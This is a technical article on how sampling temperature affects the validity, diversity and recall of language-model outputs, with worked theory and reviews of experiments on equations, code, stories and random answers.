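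The model matches the target at every other position, so only these two positions affect how often it produces a given text relative to the target. The 5 favoured tokens are a quarter of the acceptable ones, so the model produces a text containing one of them (0.90/0.25) × 0.99 = 3.56 times as often as the target does, and a text containing a neglected token (0.10/0.75) × 0.99 = 0.132 times as often. A text with an unacceptable token adds nothing to recall.

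For any λ between 0.132 and 3.56, the texts with a favoured token count in full towards recall and contribute 0.25, while the texts with a neglected token count only in proportion to their probability under the model:

recall = 0.25 + (1/λ) × N × W.

Here N is the probability of the neglected tokens at the uneven position and W is the validity at the noisy position. At t = 1 and λ = 1 this gives 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.99, or about 0.35. A higher temperature raises N, because it evens out the probabilities of the favoured and neglected tokens, and lowers W, because it moves probability to invalid tokens. Recall rises or falls with N × W.

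The table shows both factors at λ = 1. Its last column repeats the calculation for a text with ten noisy positions instead of one, using W¹⁰ in place of W.

| t | Entropy of the two positions (nats) | N, neglected tokens | W, validity | Recall, one noisy position | Recall, ten noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 10.0% | 99.0% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 13.0% | 96.8% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
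| 1.2 | 6.2 | 16.1% | 91.8% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 | 7.2 | 19.2% | 82.8% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 9.9 | 25.0% | 55.6% | 0.39 | 0.003 |
| 2.0 | 13.5 | 36.6% | 12.3% | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

Entropy goes up in every row. With one noisy position, recall gains six points by t = 1.3, then falls, returning to its starting value by about t = 1.66. At t = 2, validity is so low that the model produces even the favoured texts only 0.31 times as often as the target does. No text then counts in full, so the formula above no longer applies and recall is W/λ, or 0.12. If the noisy position did not leak, raising the temperature would only increase recall, which would reach 0.62 at t = 2 and approach 1 as t grew.

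### The turning point

Verine and colleagues write t₀ for the temperature at which recall peaks. Differentiating the logarithms of N and W shows what determines it. A small increase in t raises log N at a rate equal to the favoured tokens' share times the logarithm of the odds between one favoured and one neglected token. It lowers log W at a rate equal to the leaked share times the logarithm of the odds between one acceptable and one unacceptable token. (Both rates also carry a factor of 1/t², which cancels.) The odds are those at t = 1, which are 27 to 1 and about 495,000 to 1, so the peak comes where

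(1 − N) × ln 27 = (1 − W) × ln 495,000.

At t = 1 the left side is 0.90 × 3.30 = 2.97 and the right side is 0.01 × 13.1 = 0.13. The neglected tokens are growing proportionally more than twenty times as fast as validity is falling, so a small increase in temperature raises recall. But the right side grows with the leak. At t = 1.325 the leak reaches 20 percent, both sides equal 2.64, and recall peaks.

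With ten noisy positions, the right side is ten times as large from the start. Recall then rises by about half a percentage point to a peak near t = 1.065, and by t = 1.3 it has fallen to less than half its value at t = 1. With 23 or more noisy positions and a single uneven one, the right side is already larger at t = 1, so any increase in temperature lowers recall. A small leak can therefore cancel the benefit when it recurs at enough positions, but the number 23 is specific to this example because real texts also have many uneven positions.

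Verine and colleagues also derive a noise threshold, ε₀, which determines whether the product N × W ever turns down:

ε₀ = (V/K − 1) / (V/K − 1 + r^(ρ/(1 − K/V))).

V is the vocabulary size, ρ is the fraction of acceptable tokens the model favours, and r is the odds between a favoured and a neglected token. The product rises to a peak and then falls if the leak ε is below ε₀, but keeps rising if ε is above ε₀.

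A noisier model can escape the downturn because it has already lost most of its validity at t = 1, so a higher temperature has little left to destroy. With the numbers used here, ε₀ is 0.9995, so the leak would have to exceed 99.95 percent. A leak could plausibly exceed the threshold only when a large part of the vocabulary is acceptable, so a downturn is practically certain for a sparse target. In one illustration by Verine and colleagues, half of a 100-token vocabulary is acceptable, and ε₀ is about 0.28. The threshold does not indicate where the peak lies or how much recall rises before it.

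The size of the gain also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, a text counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its target probability. Every text meets that standard at t = 1, so recall is already 1 and a higher temperature can't improve it. Recall stays at 1 until t is about 1.8, then drops to 0.70 at t = 2. In this example, raising the temperature has a modest benefit if the goal is to produce answers in their true proportions, but none if every kind of answer only needs to turn up occasionally.

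A higher temperature helps here because the model starts out too concentrated. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that some models don't. They measured how similar two outputs for the same prompt were and divided the result by the same figure for human answers, so a value above 1 means the model is more repetitive than people. For solutions to programming problems, the four models they tested ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A model at the lower end already writes more varied programs than people do, so making its output more random would move it further from the human level.

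### How much depends on the shape of the tail

The simplified model assumes a flat tail, in which every unacceptable token has the same probability. This assumption is pessimistic because it spreads the total probability of unacceptable tokens over as many tokens as possible, and a group's weight at high temperature grows with its number of tokens. If a few hundred near misses, such as slightly wrong words, hold most of that probability, less of it belongs to the very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities a higher temperature multiplies most.

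In real models, token probabilities keep falling through the tail. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted curves to the sorted logits of several models and found that they fall in a straight line at first and then logarithmically. After the softmax, this gives a tail in which probability is proportional to 1 over some power of the token's rank. They present this as a convenient approximation. *Top-nσ* (2024) instead reports that the logits of the vast majority of tokens follow a bell curve, and it treats these tokens as noise. In its account, the gap between the noise and the informative tokens narrows at high temperatures until the noise dominates.

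The table repeats the calculation with one noisy position and λ = 1. The leak is still 1 percent in total, but now the unacceptable tokens differ in probability.

| Tail | Recall at t = 1 | t = 1.3 | t = 1.6 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Proportional to 1/rank^1.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

A tail that falls as 1/rank behaves much like a flat one. The steeper tail reverses the result at t = 2, raising recall well above its starting value. With this tail, the 100 most probable unacceptable tokens hold 93 percent of the leaked probability, compared with 0.1 percent when the tail is flat, and validity is 51 percent instead of 12 percent.

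Recall still falls with the steeper tail, but at higher temperatures. With ten noisy positions, recall at t = 1.3 is 0.38, compared with 0.15 for the flat tail, but it drops to 0.20 by t = 1.6. The general argument therefore holds for a more realistic tail, but the specific temperatures in these tables do not apply to any real model, because two models with the same leak at t = 1 can have quite different peaks.

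### A bound for every model

The simplified model is one made-up case. Verine and colleagues also prove a bound on recall that holds for any softmax model, however well it ranks its tokens. Let Z be the largest gap between two logits at the same step, over all contexts. At any step, every logit is at least the top logit minus Z. The softmax sum over V tokens is therefore at least V × exp((z_top − Z)/t), while the numerator for any token is at most exp(z_top/t). Dividing one by the other gives

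Qₜ(x) ≤ e^(Z/t) / V.

A text of L tokens then has a probability of at most (e^(Z/t)/V)^L. Recall adds up min(P(x), Qₜ(x)/λ) over the acceptable texts, and each of these terms is at most Qₜ(x)/λ. If K tokens are acceptable at every step, there are K^L acceptable texts, so

recall at λ ≤ (1/λ) × ( (K/V) × e^(Z/t) )^L.

The same bound holds for precision, without the factor 1/λ. The published theorem is slightly more general because it uses the total number of acceptable texts and lets K vary from step to step. As t grows, e^(Z/t) falls towards 1 and the bound approaches (K/V)^L/λ, which is tiny for a sparse target unless the text is very short. A high enough temperature therefore gives every model very low recall, even one that ranks every acceptable token above every unacceptable one.

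How high that temperature must be is another matter. Recall can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. At λ = 1, the bound drops below 1 only when

t > Z / ln(V/K).

With 20 acceptable tokens out of 100,000, ln(V/K) is 8.5. If the largest logit gap is 25, which makes the top token about 72 billion times as likely as the bottom one, the bound gives no information until t reaches about 2.9. The quantity inside the outer brackets is 54 at t = 2 and 0.83 at t = 3, where the bound for a text of 100 tokens is about one in 100 million. The theorem therefore goes from being uninformative to implying near-total collapse within a narrow range of temperatures.

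For a less sparse target, the result applies only at even higher temperatures. With the 3.86 percent estimated for stories, the same gap of 25 gives a critical temperature of 7.7.

The weak step in the proof is treating every token in the vocabulary as if it had the lowest logit. This is nearly accurate for a flat tail. Applied to the noisy position alone, where the gap is only 13.1, the bound at t = 2 is 0.14, and the true validity is 0.12. In a sloping tail, most tokens have logits well above the lowest and hold far more probability than the proof assumes, so validity can collapse long before the bound takes effect. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why recall fails between t = 1 and t = 2. In that range, the outcome depends on how much probability the model already leaks at t = 1, at how many positions, and across how many tokens.

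## How errors build up over a whole text

If a model picks a valid token with probability v at every step, it writes L valid tokens in a row with probability v^L. When v is 99 percent, a text of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being free of errors, and a text of 500 tokens has a 0.7 percent chance. For nine in ten texts of 1,000 tokens to be free of errors, v would have to be about 99.99 percent.

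Small rises in temperature therefore matter more over a whole text than at a single step. In the earlier simplified model, a text with 100 noisy positions would have no errors 37 percent of the time at t = 1, 4 percent at t = 1.1 and 0.02 percent at t = 1.2.

The multiplication is exact if a valid token is defined, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues define it, as one that leaves at least one valid text possible. By that definition, an odd token is not always an error. When they forced the fragment "ebriated" after the opening "In", the model continued with "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", and the scoring model gave the story full marks. Forcing "eeded" produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", an error that no later token could repair. How strict the count should be depends on the task. One wrong token ruins a string of digits and often a program, but in a long answer the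 model can correct a slip a paragraph later, so v^L is too pessimistic for such answers.

### What a bad token does to the rest of the text

A bad token also changes the probabilities at every later step. During training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the real text before it. When it generates text, the context includes its own earlier output, with any mistakes, and the model has had little training on contexts like that.

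Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure the damage by comparing two averages:

entropy = average of −log Q(text) over texts the model writes,

log loss = average of −log Q(text) over texts people write.

They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. A model that matched the target distribution exactly would be calibrated, since its texts and people's texts would come from the same distribution. A model with too little entropy tends to repeat itself. In one of their low-entropy samples, a model continuing a Wikipedia article writes a numbered list of storms that runs on through Nigel, Patty, Rupert and Sarah. A model with too much entropy becomes incoherent.

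The experiment covered 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Most tests used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens at t = 1. Cao and colleagues did this 5,000 times per dataset and compared the entropy at each step with the log loss at the same position in the human-written text.

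The models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own texts kept climbing above it. So entropy can rise during a text with no change in temperature, and the extra entropy comes from accumulated errors, not from a wider range of good continuations.

A crude model shows how this could happen. Suppose a program learns token frequencies from a training text and generates tokens at those frequencies. If it produces a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, meaning that it draws all later tokens from a distribution with higher entropy. If the probability of derailing is q per step, the share of texts that have derailed after n steps is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At q = 0.1 percent, about 10 percent of texts have derailed after 100 steps and 63 percent after 1,000. At first, the average entropy per step therefore rises almost linearly,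 and the total excess entropy grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

Cao and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1. But under the temperature formula, a higher temperature raises the probability of rare tokens relative to common ones, so in this account it increases q and texts derail sooner.

### Whether larger models derail less

The crude model also predicts how the derailing rate changes with the amount of training data. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the item at rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. If the training text has m tokens, the chance of producing a token that occurred only once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Cao and colleagues measured α at 1.5 for the code dataset, so a thousand times as much data should cut the derailing rate tenfold. For stories α was 1.11, and the same increase would only halve the rate. More data makes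 the known rare items less rare but also adds new ones, and when the tail is heavy the two effects nearly cancel.

For Wikipedia articles, α was 0.92, and the formula predicts no improvement at that value. This prediction is unreliable because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, over which the probabilities in a power law with α at or below 1 cannot sum to one.

Measurements in real models were close to these predictions. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between entropy and log loss to a power of model size. In the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about −0.13 for the two kinds of prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, a model would have to be roughly 50 million times larger to close nine tenths of the gap for prose, and roughly 700 times larger for code. In the two older families, the exponent for prose was about zero.

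Scale alone therefore seems to help little with prose and moderately with code. However, the link between heavy tails and slow improvement rests on only three datasets, and newer model families did better than older ones at both tasks. Cao and colleagues suspect that this improvement came from a late training stage on cleaner, less varied text, but outsiders cannot check because most developers have not published their training data.

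Models in everyday use still write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues attribute this to what developers do after the first stage of training. They tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, as well as instruction-tuned versions of the models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Both changes lowered entropy and raised the log loss on human text. They treat log loss, which heavily penalizes neglected text, as a measure of coverage. By that measure, the changes that made the models more stable also reduced their coverage. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the correction went too far and entropy fell below log loss.

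### Correcting the entropy without losing coverage

In theory, tempering whole texts instead of individual tokens can avoid this trade-off. This means raising the probability of every complete text to the power 1/t, then rescaling once so that the probabilities sum to one. Braverman and colleagues (2020) showed that there is always a whole-text temperature that calibrates the entropy without raising the log loss.

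Let b = 1/t, and let A and m be the quantities from the proof that entropy rises, computed over whole texts instead of tokens. If h is the average of log Q over human texts, the log loss at temperature t is A − b h. Its derivative with respect to b is m − h, so at the minimum m = h. Substituting m for h turns the log loss into A − b m, which is the entropy. So entropy and log loss are equal at the temperature with the lowest log loss. That log loss cannot be higher than at t = 1, because the minimum is taken over all temperatures, including t = 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the same property for classifiers and show that the loss is a convex function of b, so it has no other local minima.

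The obstacle is A, which sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure with a feasible number of steps could achieve the same two things. It replaces the log-probability of each candidate token x with

(1 + a) log Q(x) − a F(x),

and then applies the softmax. F(x) is the future entropy of x, meaning the expected entropy of the rest of the text if x comes next. With a above zero, the first term sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does, and the second lowers the probability of tokens that lead somewhere uncertain. The procedure starts at the last step of the text and works backwards. At each step it picks the value of a that gives the lowest log loss, then trains a predictor of future entropy for use at the step before.

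The theorem assumes that training can produce predictors whose average error is at most δ. The gap between entropy and log loss is then at most 2δ per step, plus a small term for imperfect optimisation. The log loss is also no higher than the original model's, because optimisation starts from that model (a = 0) and each adjustment can only lower the loss.

Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical. It needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, about 100 million for a text of 1,000 tokens, and each predictor needs its own set of sampled continuations. The theorem also concerns two averages, so a model could satisfy it and still write invalid texts if its log loss on human text were equally high. The theorem does show that runaway entropy can in principle be corrected without reducing coverage, at least as measured by log loss.

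### Why high validity costs diversity

Even a model that ranks its tokens perfectly can lose most of its diversity over a long text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this in Theorem 5.2 for a model whose probabilities fall geometrically with rank, so that each token has a fixed fraction r of the probability of the token ranked just above it. The theorem also assumes that every valid token ranks above every invalid one, that all valid texts have the same length, and that the number of valid choices at a step depends only on its position in the text.

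If k tokens are valid at a step, the invalid ones have a total probability of r^k. A temperature of t replaces r with r^(1/t), so the distribution remains geometric and only its steepness changes. Keeping r^k small requires a small r, but r is also the ratio between the probabilities of successive valid tokens. A distribution steep enough to suppress the invalid tokens must therefore be uneven over the valid ones.

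With ten valid tokens and a validity of 99 percent, r^10 = 0.01 and r = 0.631. The first valid token gets 36.9 percent of the probability and the tenth gets 0.6 percent. After the invalid 1 percent is discarded and the rest rescaled, the entropy is 1.73 nats, or 5.6 effective choices out of ten, so the diversity of the step is 0.56. Diversities multiply across steps just as validities do, so after ten such steps the diversity is 0.56^10, or about 0.003, and the model effectively covers 0.3 percent of the valid sequences.

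The table shows one model, with ten valid tokens per step, at increasing temperatures. At t = 1, each token is about half as probable as the one ranked just above it.

| t | Validity per step | Effective choices per step | Validity over ten steps | Diversity over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 5.6 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 90% | 8.2 | 35% | 15% |

Raising the temperature widens the range of sequences the model uses here, because the model starts out very concentrated and ranks every token correctly. But at t = 3, two in three texts contain an error, and the model still effectively uses only 15 percent of the valid sequences.

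The theorem's validity requirement applies to the whole text. Since a product of probabilities is no larger than any one of them, a text that is valid with probability 1 − ε must have a validity of at least 1 − ε at every step. This implies that diversity is at most e^(−mc), where m is the number of branching steps (steps with at least two valid tokens) and c is a positive number that depends on ε. As ε approaches zero, c approaches ln 2, so in the limit each branching step at least halves the diversity. Steps with only one valid token don't lower the bound. In much of an ordinary sentence the next token is nearly forced, so m can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

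Ten steps with ten valid tokens each allow 10 billion sequences, so even 0.3 percent of them is about 32 million. Someone who wants twenty different answers may not notice the loss. It matters more if every valid sequence should turn up about equally often, because at 99 percent validity the most probable sequence turns up about 500,000 times as often as it would under an even distribution.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked the prediction with their random-digit test, where each digit is a branching step with ten valid tokens. They used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, and strings of two, three and four digits. At a given validity, longer strings had lower diversity. The loss was greater when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum. The theorem does not cover that case, because the number of valid choices then varies with the earlier digits. The strings had at most four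 digits, so the exponential decline over longer texts remains an extrapolation.

### When the theorem fails

The bound does not apply to a model that spreads probability evenly over the valid tokens and gives all other tokens much less. If ten valid tokens have 9.9 percent each and all the others share the last 1 percent, validity is 99 percent and the model has ten effective choices. A softmax can represent this distribution by giving the valid tokens equal logits and all other tokens a much lower one. Validity would still decline with length, to about 90 percent after ten steps, but diversity would stay at 1 even after a thousand.

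The argument therefore depends on the assumption of geometric decay, which rests on curves that Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted to real logits. The top of the distribution was steep even in tasks where the correct distribution was uniform. They describe the theorem as an explanation of a mechanism, not a literal account of any model. A model trained to spread probability more evenly over the valid tokens would not face the same trade-off.

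Real models can also do worse than the theorem suggests, because they rank some invalid tokens above valid ones. A companion theorem shows a similar compounding loss for methods that cut off the tail.

### Heating whole texts instead of tokens

Errors may build up over a text because the usual method applies the temperature to one token at a time, which Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call myopic in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. In their example, a model asked to choose an action answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with a probability of 30 percent each, and something irrelevant 10 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature suppresses the irrelevant answers, but it also makes the other three unequal, because the model first chooses between "tap" at 60 percent and "close" at 30. At t = 0.5, "close door" falls to 20 percent, while the other two rise to 39 percent each. At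 t = 2, "close door" becomes the most likely at 33 percent, and the other two fall to 24 percent each. Applying the temperature to the whole text would keep the three answers equally likely.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that per-token and whole-text temperature give different distributions in general. The probability of a token is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that continue from it. Per-token temperature adds up these probabilities before raising the total to the power 1/t, while whole-text temperature raises each text's probability to that power before adding them up.

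A two-token example shows the difference. Suppose the vocabulary is *a* and *b*, and every text has two tokens. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. The second is *a* with probability 0.9 if the first is *a*, and 0.5 if the first is *b*. The text *aa* has probability 0.54, *ab* has 0.06, and *ba* and *bb* have 0.20 each. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) work through this case for t = 0.5 in *Sharpen Without Search*, and the same arithmetic gives the results for t = 2.

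| Method | aa | ab | ba | bb | Texts starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 54% | 6% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Per-token, t = 0.5 | 68% | 1% | 15% | 15% | 31% |
| Whole-text, t = 0.5 | 78% | 1% | 11% | 11% | 21% |
| Per-token, t = 2 | 41% | 14% | 22% | 22% | 45% |
| Whole-text, t = 2 | 39% | 13% | 24% | 24% | 48% |

For the last row, the square roots of the four probabilities are 0.735, 0.245, 0.447 and 0.447, which add up to 1.874. The two texts starting with b contribute 0.894 of that, or 48 percent. Per-token heating uses only the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives b 45 percent.

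The token b gains more under whole-text heating because its continuation is uncertain. If q(z) is the probability of a continuation z after a given token, whole-text temperature multiplies the per-token weight of that token by

Σ q(z)^(1/t).

For t above 1, this sum is 1 when the continuation is certain and larger when it is spread out. With n equally likely continuations, it is n^(1 − 1/t). Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the factor through the Rényi entropy of the continuation. They state the result for cooling, where the sum is below 1 and whole-text temperature gives less weight to uncertain continuations. The same algebra applies to heating, where whole-text temperature gives them more weight. In the correction that Cao and colleagues propose, a corresponds to 1/t − 1, which is negative when t is above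 1, so the penalty on future entropy likewise becomes a bonus.

This preference can be useful when the temperature is lowered. Karan and Du approximate whole-text cooling by repeatedly redrawing parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change according to its probability. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8 percent of 500 competition maths problems, against 69.0 percent for ordinary low-temperature sampling and 49.6 percent at t = 1. The method generated about nine times as many tokens.

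With heating, the same preference makes derailing more likely. Suppose a bad token has a probability of 0.1 percent at some step. After a good token, the model chooses evenly among 10 tokens at each later step, and after the bad one it chooses evenly among 1,000. Per-token heating at t = 2 raises the bad token's probability to 3 percent. Whole-text heating also multiplies its odds by √(1,000/10) = 10 for every remaining step. With three steps left, the bad token's probability rises to 97 percent. These numbers are invented, but Cao and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty does grow after it has gone wrong.

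Heating the whole text always raises its total entropy, because a whole text is a single draw from a single distribution, whereas per-token heating can occasionally lower it. Mattei and Loureiro also show that, among distributions with a chosen entropy, tempering gives the one closest to the original model, but that one is not necessarily the closest to the target. When a model's entropy h is above its log loss m, the loss falls as b rises, so the best whole-text temperature is below 1. Because the loss is convex, every whole-text temperature above 1 makes it worse. The base models in the experiments were in this position. The largest instruction-tuned models had entropy below their log loss, so a small amount of whole-text heating, if it could be computed, would improve their coverage by this measure.

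## Experiments that raise the temperature

When a small network writes multiplication equations, a higher temperature at first helps it cover more of the correct ones. Past a certain point its recall drops, eventually to zero. With stories and competition programs the early gain is slight or absent, but the drop still comes. Verine and colleagues ran these tests, along with a further one on easier programs:

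| Task | Models | Temperatures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication equations | Small network trained from scratch | 0.1 to 5 | Share of outputs that are correct | Based on the number of different correct equations |
| CodeContests (hard programming problems) | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.2 to 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 minus pass@1 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | Olmo-1B | 0.1 to 1.8 | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours |
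| MathQA-Python (simple programming problems) | Olmo-1B and a tuned Llama 3.1 8B | A few values from 0.5 to 1.6 | pass@1 | pass@100 minus pass@1 |

Lowering the temperature increased precision in every setup but one, and reduced recall. Raising it reduced precision without a matching gain in recall.

### Multiplication equations

The network writes equations such as "12×34=20", where the result is the remainder after dividing the product by 97. The target distribution gives every pair of two-digit numbers the same probability and allows one result per pair. Since this distribution is known exactly, Verine and colleagues could compute recall without embeddings or a judge.

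One experiment used a four-layer network trained on 25,000 deliberately skewed examples. The first digit of the first number came from one half of the ten digits with probability b and from the other half with probability 1 − b. With a small b, the network learned to neglect five digits that are as common as the others in the target distribution. This setup closely follows the simplified model described earlier. The skewed digit is the uneven position, and the digits of the result are positions where only one token is acceptable, so probability that leaks to other tokens can easily cause errors.

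Recall rose with temperature, peaked and then fell to zero, as the theory predicts. The limiting case, in which all tokens are equally likely, explains the fall. If the vocabulary contains only the ten digits, the multiplication sign and the equals sign, then four of the eight positions accept only one token, and uniform sampling would produce a correct equation about once in 43,000 attempts.

The gain depends on how many equations the researchers draw, because a pair counts if it appears correctly just once. If the network gives a neglected pair a tenth of its fair share of probability, the pair has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample with as many equations as there are pairs. In a sample 30 times as large, the chance is 95 percent, so a higher temperature can improve it only slightly.

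This experiment shows that a trained network can behave like the simplified model. But Verine and colleagues built the task to resemble their theory, and its vocabulary is tiny, so the location of the peak doesn't apply to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Competition programs

Verine and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 3.1 on 165 difficult problems from CodeContests. Two were the standard instruction-tuned models. The other two were trained further with RLEF, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its programs pass tests. As the temperature rose towards 2, recall improved little or not at all, then declined.

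The recall score is pass@100 minus precision, so it can rise when a model fails more often. When precision falls, pass@100 falls by the same amount if recall stays level, and by the sum of the two losses if recall also falls. A small rise in recall would show that the model solved more problems only if it exceeded the loss of precision. The results therefore give no sign that a high temperature helped these models solve more problems in 100 attempts, and temperatures at the top of the range clearly reduced the number they solved.

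The 8-billion-parameter model after RLEF was the only one whose precision did not respond to temperature. Verine and colleagues don't explain why, but the extra training may have concentrated the distribution so much that moderate changes in temperature rarely altered the chosen token. RLEF also raised precision and lowered recall, which they connect to earlier findings that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. Some of the drop in recall could come from the subtraction, which also lowers the score of a model that succeeds reliably.

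### Stories

After ordinary training on the WritingPrompts dataset, Olmo-1B, a small open model, had a precision of 81.4 percent and a recall of 8.9 percent at t = 1. About nine in ten human stories therefore lay outside the region that the model's stories covered. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored about the same, with a precision of 77.4 percent and a recall of 8.1 percent.

Verine and colleagues then varied Olmo-1B's temperature from 0.1 to 1.8. Recall again showed little or no improvement before it fell. They used 2,000 texts for each estimate, half as many as Le Bronnec and colleagues, whose recall estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points across redrawn samples. Verine and colleagues could therefore have missed a gain of one point, but not one large enough to fix a recall of 8.9 percent.

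Nearest-neighbour recall fell at high temperatures, even though scattered nonsensical outputs tend to inflate it. This makes the decline easier to trust than a small gain would have been.

Changing the temperature from step to step did no better. Verine and colleagues tried KL-guided sampling, a 2023 method that does this and had improved diversity in summaries and answers to questions. Ordinary sampling at t = 1 had a precision of 84.8 percent and a recall of 8.6 percent. The strongest guidance they tried lowered these to 75.7 and 6.1 percent. Weaker guidance gave results closer to ordinary sampling, but no setting raised recall above that of ordinary sampling. They suggest that the method may suit tasks with a source text better than open-ended stories.

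Verine and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and noticed degenerate text even at t = 1. They used t = 0.5 for most tests of that model. At that temperature, its stories had a precision of 83.3 percent and a recall of only 4.4 percent. The model may already have given too much probability to unsuitable tokens at t = 1, before any increase in temperature.

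### Easier programs, and a discrepancy

On MathQA-Python, recall alone favours a high temperature, but including precision changes the result. Verine and colleagues found that Olmo-1B with ordinary training had its highest recall at t = 1.6 among the settings tried. The table includes a model trained with c-Div, one of their alternative losses, because its scores help show how reliable the numbers are.

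| Olmo-1B on MathQA-Python | pass@1 | Reported recall | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, t = 1 | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary training, t = 1.6 | 20 | 47 | 67 |
| c-Div, t = 1, in the comparison of training methods | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| c-Div, t = 1, in the comparison at highest recall | 21 | 50 | 71 |

When the temperature was raised from t = 1 to t = 1.6, reported recall for the model with ordinary training rose by about 10 points, but pass@100 fell by about 12. Taken at face value, the model solved fewer problems with 100 attempts at the higher temperature.

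But the numbers at t = 1 and t = 1.6 come from two different comparisons. The c-Div model has the same settings in both, yet its pass@1 is 30.1 in one and 21 in the other, and its pass@100 differs by about 5 points. If the same shift applied to the model with ordinary training, its drop between t = 1 and t = 1.6 would shrink from about 12 points to about 6. It would still be a drop, but this estimate is a guess because the difference between the comparisons is unexplained.

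The Alpaca-tuned Llama showed the opposite trend over a lower range of temperatures. At t = 0.5, its pass@1 of 8.8 and reported recall of 39.0 add up to a pass@100 of 47.8. At t = 1, the figures were 6.7 and 49, for a pass@100 of about 56. Raising the temperature to t = 1 seems to have helped this model solve more problems, although these numbers also come from separate comparisons.

Another entry is harder to believe because it puts the same Llama's highest precision at t = 1.6, with pass@1 and recall both at 10, while Verine and colleagues report that precision generally rises as the temperature falls. The temperature labels match those in the neighbouring results for Olmo-1B, which suggests a copying error. MathQA-Python is therefore weak evidence about temperature in either direction.

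### Random digits and US states

Much of this uncertainty disappears when researchers can list every valid answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for random digits, separated by commas and without spaces, and for the name of a random US state. They then computed the probability of each valid answer at each temperature:

1. Take a valid answer, such as "4,7,1".
2. Give the model the prompt and each opening part of that answer in turn, and record the logits for the next token.
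3. Divide those logits by t, apply the softmax and read off the probability of the token that the answer needs next.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, then repeat the process for every other valid answer.

Validity is the total probability of all valid answers. The remaining probability belongs to invalid answers, which don't need to be listed. If each digit and each comma is a single token, 221 contexts are enough to cover all 1,000 answers with three digits. Only the third step uses temperature, so the same recorded logits can be reused for any number of temperatures. The method has no sampling noise and doesn't need a second model to judge the answers.

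Olmo-3-7B-Instruct made a few three-digit sequences orders of magnitude more likely than the rest, although a random choice should make all 1,000 equally likely. Raising the temperature shifted probability towards the rare sequences and made the valid answers more even among themselves, but it also raised the total probability of invalid answers until they made up most of the output.

The result was the same for US states. At first, a few states had most of the probability. Raising the temperature spread it more evenly across the states, but a large share went to invalid answers before the distribution over states was close to uniform.

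Bad ranking can't be the whole explanation. In a related test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that valid tokens ranked above invalid ones throughout the state task, at every temperature. Raising the temperature still shifted probability to the invalid tokens, because they were far more numerous.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report validity and diversity instead of recall, but validity limits recall. At λ = 1, each valid answer adds at most its own probability to density-based recall, so recall cannot exceed validity. Once invalid answers hold more than half of the probability, recall is below 0.5, however evenly the valid ones share the rest.

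These tests count an answer as invalid if it has a space after each comma or a sentence before the digits, so some of the invalid probability may belong to replies that a person would accept. The answers are also very short, because the number of possible sequences grows tenfold with each added digit. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the tasks as diagnostic tools and do not present them as a full account of open-ended writing.

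### Product ideas

Researchers had noticed the limits of temperature well before these tests. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2020), Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature to trace the trade-off between quality and diversity for several text generators. Ordinary models trained on log loss did better than the adversarially trained models then popular. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that text chosen for its high probability became dull and repetitive, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they attributed to the distribution's unreliable tail. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn and colleagues found that temperature correlated weakly with the novelty of stories and moderately with their incoherence.

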